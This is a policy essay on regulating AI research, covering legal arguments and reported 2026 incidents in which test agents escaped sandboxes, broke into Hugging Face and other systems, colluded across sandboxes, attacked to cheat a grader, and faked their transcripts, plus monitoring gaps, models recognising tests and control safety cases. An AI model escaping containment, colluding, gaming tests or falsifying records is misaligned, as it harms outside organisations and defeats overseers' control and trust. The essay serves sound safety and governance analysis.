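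Whether a request is misuse often depends on context the model doesn't have. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password may ask for a persuasive email, just as a marketing department would. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. These also work against attacks made without AI or with models from other countries. Restricting powerful models could backfire, because defenders need them to find flaws in their own systems.

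Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to catch badly behaved systems early. In their example, a robot that stole paper clips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would never get control of a factory. This reasoning applies to systems that wait for people to give them more responsibility, but not to an agent that escapes from a test and takes access nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as a case of misalignment, in which a system acts against its makers' intentions, but they consider *catastrophic* misalignment speculative. Even if they are right, there may still be plenty of smaller accidents to deal with.

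Their essay also supports regulation more than its admirers sometimes suggest. It describes how competition led to unsafe mines, steamboats and meatpacking plants until regulators made companies bear the costs. It approves of the emphasis on regulating use over development, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

In November 2026 the two joined Rishi Bommasani to found a research organisation, STABL, and restated their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Calling it transformative is a smaller concession than it sounds, since the 2025 essay had used the same word for electricity. Their view has changed more on recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they thought AI research was more likely to be automated gradually than in a sudden leap,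 and said that the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant to AI's impact. The first item on their research agenda is now measuring progress towards self-improvement, because they want early warning of its effects.

Their central argument has not changed. They still expect AI's effects to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI can do, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

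Their interest in early warning makes a strict version of the view harder to defend. Automated AI research happens inside companies, often on models that nobody outside them has seen. If its progress matters to the public, outsiders need some information about the research, and the transparency exception from 2025 would have to cover work that never becomes a product.

### Code as speech

Researchers in the United States also have a constitutional argument. In the 1990s the government controlled the export of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them, much as it controlled weapons. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein would have needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, with a paper explaining the idea. According to Internet Library, under the later version of the rules, officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to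 the President, who could then take as long as he liked.

Bernstein sued under the First Amendment's protection of free speech and won in the trial court. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with him two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas in "much the same way that mathematicians use equations", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. The panel ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens.

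The victory stopped being a precedent that September, when the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government loosened its export rules in January 2000, and the larger group never ruled.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. An encryption program explains a method to a reader and also encrypts messages, and the government may have a legitimate interest in regulating the second function.

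In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI. They support restrictions on dangerous models, which makes their doubts about some restrictions more credible. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads out to exchange ideas.

Mark and Scher then consider two policies. Under approval regulation, a developer would need permission to train a model, release its weights or let outsiders use it. If a court treated this as a limit on speech, the scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The encryption rules failed partly because the government could leave an application undecided indefinitely. A scheme that targeted particular content would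 also have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, while any other scheme would need only a substantial connection to an important interest. Mark and Scher expect a carefully designed scheme to survive this review.

Mark and Scher are less confident about the second policy, which would classify AI research as secret. To stop a publication in advance, the government must show that it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did bar the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher wrote that AI had not yet demonstrated destruction of that kind. Government lawyers could cite the intrusion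 at Hugging Face, though it was far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb.

### Publishing a method and running an experiment

The encryption cases were about publication, and nobody tried to stop Bernstein from running Snuffle on his own computer. Mark and Scher explain the difference between expression and function using the example of a skyscraper. An architect's plans communicate ideas, but the First Amendment does not exempt the building from needing fire exits.

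The table applies this reasoning to the hacking agent. The last row is an inference from the skyscraper example, and all of it is uncertain because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

| Possible rule | What it limits | What a US court would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| No publication of the training method | Speech | Proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
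| Approval before release of the weights | Distribution of a working tool | Perhaps no speech test; otherwise clear standards, quick decisions and a strong public interest |
| Approval before training | Mostly conduct, though the training code may count as speech | Much the same as for release |
| A sealed network during tests | Conduct | Whatever it requires of an ordinary safety rule |

The argument from rights is therefore strong against secrecy orders but weak against containment rules. Some cases fall in between. If officials banned an experiment because they disliked what its results might reveal, a judge could reasonably see the ban as an attempt to suppress knowledge. A rule that let the laboratory study any question, provided the test network had no connection to the internet, would be much easier to defend.

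In a post collected in a dataset on Hugging Face, LeCun also endorsed an argument by the computer scientist Julian Togelius that regulating AI research, as opposed to products, would require an unacceptable amount of policing. This is persuasive for research that anyone can do on a laptop, since inspectors would have to monitor people's own machines, but less so for frontier training, which takes place in a few enormous data centres.

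### Harm before any use

The view is weakest on accidents like the hacking agent's escape into a hospital's computers, which could happen before there was a product to regulate. The EU's research exemption has the same weakness, although it does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

Supporters can reply that existing law already protects the hospital. O'Sullivan and Thierer list contract law, product-defect law and torts, the civil wrongs for which a victim can sue. Under Etzioni's second guideline, "the AI did it" is no defence. Breaking into computers is also a crime, whether a person or an AI does it.

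Criminal law would be of limited help. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires a person to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or intentionally damaged it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the offender to know that the access or act is unauthorised. A researcher who aimed the agent at the hospital would be guilty under either. One who built a faulty sandbox would probably not be, because they never meant the agent to reach the hospital, and prosecutors cannot charge the agent.

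Civil liability covers more cases, since the hospital could sue for negligence without proving intent. It would have to show that the laboratory took less care than a reasonable laboratory would have, which is hard if the field has no agreed standard for containing an agent. A court could hear experts and set a standard itself, but it would then be writing a safety rule for research, one accident at a time, with less technical help than a regulator would have. Some courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could exclude a company that spent heavily on cleaning up its systems but suffered no physical damage.

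The reply therefore works best for a modest accident with a known cause and a laboratory that can pay, and works badly when the damage exceeds the laboratory's assets or a thief uses the agent a year later. O'Sullivan and Thierer would weaken it further by keeping and expanding intermediaries' immunity for what third parties do. If lawmakers extended that immunity to AI developers, the thief's victims could lose their claim against the laboratory.

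Resilience addresses some of this better. A hospital that has fixed its old machines is safer from the escaped agent, the thief and an ordinary criminal, without having to know which of them is attacking. But the hospital pays for the repairs, while the laboratory gets the benefit of the experiment. Hospitals also replace equipment slowly, for the same reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to adopt AI slowly.

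Supporters could also broaden the definition of a use to include any contact with other people's computers. The law would then apply to a test on the open internet, but researchers could still train models, publish methods and run sealed experiments without permission. Aviation has a similar division between the wind tunnel and the test flight. This version keeps most of what LeCun and Polanyi wanted to protect, but it depends on experiments staying sealed, and an agent may break out of a network that its makers believed was closed. Someone would have to decide how secure a sandbox must be before the work inside it is exempt, and that decision would itself be a rule about research.

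## Whether AI research endangers people outside the laboratory

The three views disagree first about whether AI research endangers people who have no part in it. The case that it does became much stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. OpenAI later published a detailed account of what its staff had seen before the break-in.

### From a sighting in May to an intrusion in July

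The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. One of the two models that took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. OpenAI (2026) said after disclosing the incident that it never intended to release the other, a research prototype that did most of the damage. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on both because the test cannot measure a model's hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. The models got out of their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised part of Hugging Face's live systems.

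There had been warnings for weeks. The table combines the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with details from the company's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet from tasks that did not allow it | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
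| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Staff found a serious compromise, repaired the faults they knew about and restarted the evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
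| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | After a new alert, OpenAI began stopping the test and traced the intrusion to its own agents |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the day OpenAI made the connection. Some of the early incidents were unrelated to hacking tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent that had been asked only to complete a spreadsheet tried to reach the internet in May when it needed files it could not open. Later that month, agents in a separate research project created a repository on Hugging Face using login details that strangers had left exposed. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

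### What a safety engineer would have missed at OpenAI

Aircraft and medical-device makers look for hazards early, demand more evidence of safety where the harm could be worse, and have someone else check the work. They reassess a system after changes and accidents, and they give a named person the power to stop work.

OpenAI's engineers foresaw that an agent might make uncontrolled connections to the outside world, so they built and tested a sandbox to prevent it. They did not expect agents in separate sandboxes to start working together.

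On the second point, OpenAI did nearly the opposite of what an aircraft maker would do when it ran one of its most dangerous tests with less protection than an ordinary customer's chat gets. It had a scientific reason to leave out safeguards that make the model refuse, because refusals would spoil the measurement. But a monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning and actions would not affect the results. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on this test. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company has improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

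Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the sandbox before the test or the restart on 7 July. The restart looks like the worst decision in the sequence. Two days earlier, responders had found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They fixed the faults they knew about, and within about a day the agents had found another. The leaders handling the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Under the rule for restarting a halted device trial, which requires outside approval, OpenAI would at least have had to explain to someone else why it thought the problem was solved.

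It is also unclear who at OpenAI was supposed to stop the run in June. The company has since paused training, added new monitoring, and written clearer rules about who should stop a run.

Safety-critical methods might not have found the software flaws the agents used, since nobody knew about some of them. But stopping on 27 June, or keeping the test switched off after 5 July, would very probably have protected Hugging Face whatever the flaws were. OpenAI did better on reporting. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public the next day.

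### What METR and Redwood Research concluded

OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. In the same report, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

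Most of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they wanted to help the group cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set, and had already worked out how to produce the right answers anyway. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got the answers, so they broke into Hugging Face hoping to find clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in was unnecessary. A few agents refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics.

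Some agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, the agent faked results by appearing to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators saw were small trials, but a skilful fake would be harder to spot, and they say they may have missed some.

The investigation provides good evidence about the agents but much weaker evidence about the company. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions. Their remit excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response, so what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and says these agents are often unreliable. It also says that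 it needs good relations with AI companies, and that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging them from inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them, but unlike an air-accident investigation, this one depended on the company's invitation.

Before these reports appeared, other people in the industry knew little more than the public did. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoiding journalists' questions in July because the company was still investigating.

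### The Medicare breach

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September from an email to a public mailbox for reporting security problems, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay and about how OpenAI had reported the incident. The government set up a taskforce to investigate and to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. OpenAI replied that it had notified the organisations affected and was giving them technical help.

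iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that the agent opened "public and non-public files". Prime Minister Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached personal information at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Three other government systems were also potentially compromised, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026).

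As evidence about research, the case depends on what the agent was doing there. If it was working for OpenAI, this was a second laboratory accident. If it was working for a customer, it was a problem with a product, which all three views would allow governments to regulate. The delay is worrying in both cases. At least 72 days passed between the breach and the email, more than twice the 30 days that a medical-device maker has to report a serious injury. (The device maker's time runs from when it learns of the event, so the comparison is fair only if OpenAI knew early on.)

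### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has lost control of tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

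The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem, though no configuration error was involved. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off. The model also had internet access, which was the institute's standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default.

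These cases provide the nearest thing to an accident rate, but the figures differ enormously.

| Where investigators looked | Incidents | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 runs of the institute's test | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| 141,000 transcripts of Anthropic's hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 481 million Anthropic transcripts of many kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

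The first figure is about 25 million times the last. It comes from one capable model on one exercise with an open connection, while the 481 million transcripts include a huge amount of work in which Claude probably had no reason or means to attack anyone. The two organisations may also have counted acts of different severity. Anthropic's counts also depend on how it searched. Its first scan missed the fourth case because it left out some transcripts from tests that had internet access. The wider scan found the same four cases and nothing else as serious, which is reassuring, although Claude did much of the reading.

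### METR's review of Anthropic's claim that its risk was low

Small accidents do not show that a catastrophe is likely, and Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that one is not. The company says its models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that the bad behaviour it knows about would do little harm on average. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive bad tendencies that nobody has noticed. It also argues that if it is wrong about some of this, its monitoring and other barriers would probably limit the damage.

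Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mostly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and did not think its evidence was enough to rule out dangerous tendencies with confidence. They also doubted that its methods would detect a rise in risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

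Safety that depends on a model being weak is fragile, because a successor that may be stronger arrives within months. An aircraft stays safe because of how people design and maintain it. METR had much fuller access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

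The October review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues judged an argument but did not inspect the safeguards.

### How much harm, and from how many laboratories

A sceptic could accept all these facts and still think the danger is modest. At Hugging Face, the agents ran programs on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data. That is a serious intrusion, but criminals regularly do worse to companies. Accounts of the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins mention no injuries, whereas laboratory accidents in biology have killed people.

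The damage was small partly because Hugging Face cut the agents off after a few days, and partly because the agents were looking for clues about a test, which were of very little use to anyone else. They had administrator-level control of some systems and could have deleted or leaked far more. The sandbox did not limit the damage once they were out. A similar break-in at a hospital could interrupt patients' care even if the agents were not trying to cause harm, so the damage in July is not a good upper limit on the damage such a break-in could do.

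The sceptic has a stronger case about how few laboratories are involved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's early 2026 trial of a way to assess risks from AI agents inside frontier companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Running hundreds or thousands of agents for days on hacking problems takes computing power that very few organisations have, and most machine-learning papers involve no such work. A student who trains a program to recognise birds can waste electricity and publish a wrong result, but the program cannot break into anyone's computer. Putting that student through the same review as OpenAI would be as disproportionate as making every biologist wear an air-supplied suit.

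The number of laboratories is small but may grow. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. A university group could then run ExploitGym with a weaker sandbox than OpenAI's and no staff on call at night.

### How each view reads the incidents

People who think researchers should bind themselves can point out that the July test was also bad science. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed while attacking Hugging Face. A careful experimenter would have wanted to know whether they were solvable, and would have given the agents a way to report that they were stuck. The faked transcripts also undermined the record that any result depends on. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests, a model was told that it was in a simulation when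 it was not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

So researchers had good internal reasons to prevent nearly everything that went wrong. But they had the same reasons in May and June, when OpenAI saw cheating and disallowed connections but continued the run. This suggests that the professional motive was too weak, or that the people who felt it could not stop the run. Supporters of self-regulation might reply that the field has only just learned how serious these signs are, and that a profession often forms its habits after its first bad accidents.

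The Hugging Face incident is a strong example for people who want outside rules. Hugging Face did not agree to the test, gained nothing from it and spent days investigating an attacker it could not identify. The only company that could have identified the attacker did not realize it had the information to do so. A regulator told about the May sightings or the June alert might have asked for a halt. The British incident complicates this view because a government body enabled internet access for a hacking test, and its agents affected outsiders in a fifth of the runs. Moving a dangerous experiment from a company to the state does not make it safe, so the argument for outside rules requires someone to check every tester, including government bodies.

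Hugging Face's response gives some support to those who would regulate only how AI is used. The company detected the attack, stopped it and began reconstructing it before hearing from OpenAI. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that its defenders first tried a leading American model, but its safeguards got in their way, so they used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that restrictions on models could hurt defenders in this way. The agents also used passwords that people had left in public, where anyone could have found them.

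But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team, and many hospitals are less prepared. A law about products would not have covered the prototype either, since OpenAI never planned to sell it. The incidents are therefore strong evidence against leaving all research unregulated. They are much weaker evidence against a version of this view that treats contact with other people's computers as a use, provided somebody checks that sealed experiments are sealed.

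### What better records could settle

People would disagree less about how dangerous AI research is if laboratories counted the same things. There is currently no agreed way to count even the July incident, which could be one incident, because there was one intrusion into one company, or about 700, because that many agents joined. A useful record would include the number of runs, the number in which an agent acted on a system outside the test, how bad the result was, whether the internet was reachable, which safeguards were on, and how thoroughly anyone had looked for problems.

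AI laboratories can test for rare incidents more easily than aircraft makers, because they can repeat a test thousands of times. About 30,000 independent runs without an incident would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the incident rate was below 1 in 10,000. But runs are not independent if agents can pass messages to one another or if every sandbox has the same flaw. Hundreds of attacks might then occur the day after 30,000 clean runs, so the runs would have to cover many different set-ups, models and weeks.

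Near misses would help because they are more common than accidents. Kahn and Forlini report that OpenAI's prototype had escaped its sandbox in other tests without entering another company's systems. Anyone who saw these events together with the late-May sightings and the June alert, as NASA sees aviation's incident reports together, might have noticed a pattern. After the Hugging Face incident, METR also asked for independent investigations into root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would search a model's training data to see how often the model had behaved similarly before, and might remove parts of the data and retrain the model to find the cause.

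Such records could also show how broadly any rule needs to apply. If nearly all the incidents came from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, strict containment at a handful of laboratories would deal with most of the danger without restricting anyone else. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts suggests that a narrow rule of this kind could work, but the case of OpenAI's agent with the spreadsheet suggests a broader one is needed, because nobody would have listed that task as a dangerous experiment.

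## Whether safety-critical methods fit systems that cannot be fully specified

If AI research can hurt people outside the laboratory, one remedy is to apply the methods that made flying safe. Most of those methods start from a written specification. Nobody can write a complete one for a frontier model, so some of the methods may not work on AI at all.

### Why nobody can check a model line by line

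An engineer can check reverse-thrust software by tracing a requirement to a few lines of code and testing them. A trained model also has requirements, such as "find the runway in this image", but nobody writes the code that meets them. Instead, training sets millions or billions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to any one requirement.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why aviation's usual checks work poorly for machine learning. Engineers cannot trace requirements to weights that no human can interpret. Structural coverage, the measure that would require a tester to try the dangerous lever position, also loses its value. Every input exercises every artificial neuron to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage while leaving almost everything about the model's behaviour unknown.

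The usual error rates in machine learning are also far from what aviation needs. The National Academies describe a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, as excellent, while the most critical conventional systems aim for failure rates below one in a billion. They conclude that learning from data alone will hardly close that gap. They also describe an older network that mistook a school bus for an ostrich after a change to the image too small for a person to see.

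Mathematicians can prove some properties of very small neural networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes an exact method that took hours on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons and timed out after a day on slightly larger ones.

General-purpose agents are also hard to specify. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on the safety of critical software since the 1980s, place AI systems on a scale from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". Correct behaviour is easy to define for a car's camera software, which either spots a pedestrian or misses them. At the other end, Bloomfield and Rushby find it hard even to say what correct behaviour would be, because people often recognise a good result only when they see it (*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, 2025).

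The hacking agent is near that end. A script can check whether it reached the hidden file, but nobody could list every unacceptable way to reach it. Engineers can, however, specify the sandbox exactly, by requiring that no message leave the network. Much of the disagreement about borrowing methods from aviation is about whether to check the agent or what surrounds it.

### How many clean runs are enough

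Without a specification to check against, a laboratory can run the agent many times and count failures. Suppose the agent fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below some limit, the laboratory needs so many clean runs that an agent at the limit would have had only a 5% chance of producing them:

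(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean one-hour runs needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | About 340,000 years | About 340 years |

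*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the best-known case against testing of this kind. It considers a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, ten times stricter than the last row. At that rate, a single copy of the software would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at the same time would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

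They also asked whether engineers could reach the target faster by fixing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. An AI company that patches each bad behaviour as it appears faces a similar difficulty, because the remaining faults are the ones that rarely cause failures.

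In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a tester knows nothing beforehand about a system's failure rate and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *s* hours is:

*t* ÷ (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. A tester who has good reasons to trust the design can be more optimistic, but those reasons must come from outside the test.

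Testing for this many hours is more feasible for AI than for aircraft, because a model is easy to copy. A million copies could complete 3 billion hours in about four months. At a hypothetical price of $1 an hour, the test would cost $3 billion, which a frontier company might pay for one model. The greater obstacle is that the runs would probably provide less evidence than 3 billion independent trials.

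### When clean runs mislead

Suppose a laboratory completes 300,000 runs without a failure, 1,000 in each of 300 different set-ups. If all the runs in a set-up succeed or fail together, perhaps because they share one setting, the laboratory has done only 300 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 100,000.

Dependence also weakens the case for backups. An agent might try to leave its sandbox once in 1,000 runs, and a second AI that monitors it might miss one attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, an unnoticed attempt occurs once in 100,000 runs. But if the unusual situations that trigger the attempts also cause the monitor to miss them, the true rate could be close to 1 in 1,000. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on ordinary software in the 1980s, with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs.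 As Butler and Finelli recount, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two models trained on much the same data may well share weaknesses too.

Conditions also change after testing. If a tenth of an agent's later work is of a kind that the tests left out, the clean runs put no upper limit on the failure rate for that tenth, and the agent could in principle fail at all of it. Levy and Perl cite a study in which even trivial changes in wording or format made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time. A new version of the model also needs new tests, however many its predecessor passed.

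The worst case is a model that behaves well because it detects the test. If it detects 99% of the 300,000 runs as tests, only 3,000 show how it behaves in real use, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. If it detects all of them, the test gives no limit. The laboratory usually cannot tell which case applies. An autopilot has no comparable way to detect a test flight and behave differently during it.

### A safety case for one training run

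Because no single test is enough, engineers in several industries combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Suppose the laboratory plans three weeks of reinforcement learning for its next hacking agent. The main claim of the safety case would be that the agent will not reach any computer outside the training network, and this might rest on three smaller claims.

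| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that the team must answer |
|---|---|---|
| The training network has no route to the internet | Another team inspects every connection, then spends two weeks trying to get out | The agent may find a software flaw that nobody knows about |
| If the agent leaves its sandbox, a monitor raises an alarm within five minutes | The monitor catches all 200 staged escapes | Staff invented those escapes, and the agent may invent another kind |
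| Someone will stop the run within ten minutes of an alarm | Staff pass three surprise drills, one of them at 3 a.m. | The person on call may decide that a real alarm is false |

The case would also state that it covers only this model, these tools and these three weeks. The team would have to revise the case before continuing if it connected the agent to a new tool in the second week.

By the 3/*n* rule, 200 staged escapes without a miss show only that the monitor misses fewer than 1.5% of escapes like those. A drill that staff pass three times is even weaker evidence. But the team can see which parts of the argument have the least support and decide what to work on next.

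Some safety arguments avoid probability almost entirely. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right material. That is a much stronger reason for confidence than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. The nearest equivalent for the hacking agent is a set of computers with no physical link to the outside world. The agent cannot create that link by writing a program, though the argument is not perfect because somebody still has to carry results out.

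Tomek Korbak and colleagues took another approach in *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), which deals with an AI agent used inside the company that built it. Because they do not assume that the agent is well-intentioned, a red team produces versions of the model that try to steal data, and the company measures whether its safeguards stop them. This partly avoids the problem of models that recognise tests, because a version made to attack should do so even if it recognises the test. The company must still show that its red team brought out the model's full ability to steal data, and that the safeguards will work as well in real use as in the exercise.

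### Arguing for the answer one wants

People who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, say the main hazards in using them are complacency and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

Their remedy, Assurance 2.0, requires each step of the argument to follow logically from the one below it. Anyone can attach a "defeater", a recorded doubt like those in the table's last column, and the team must refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also want reviewers to ask whether a piece of evidence would look the same if the claim were false.

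That last test is hard for AI to pass. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent would attack strangers in real use but hide this in tests. A harmless agent and a deceptive one would both produce a clean record, so a clean record should leave the team's estimate at 10%. The team would learn more from one test in which the two kinds of agent would behave differently than from another 100,000 runs in which they would behave the same.

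Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, is more sceptical of the whole approach. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she objects that a person asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She argues that engineers should start by assuming the system is dangerous and try to find out how.

In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that many of the people who produced the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork.

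Defeaters answer part of this criticism well, because they give people a reason to record doubts. They work only if someone with nothing to gain from the project looks for them and has time to do so. In an AI laboratory, the people who know enough to raise the best doubts may also be those waiting to start the run.

### Looking for hazards without a specification

In Leveson's own method, STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis), analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and ask how each control action could be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give a command too early or too late, or end it too soon or continue it for too long.

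In the hacking experiment, one control action is the order to stop. Staff might not give it because an alarm looks false, which resembles OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its run continue. They might give it too late because the alarm goes to a team that is asleep. Or they might restart the run before anyone understands what happened. An analyst can identify all three failures without knowing anything about the model's weights.

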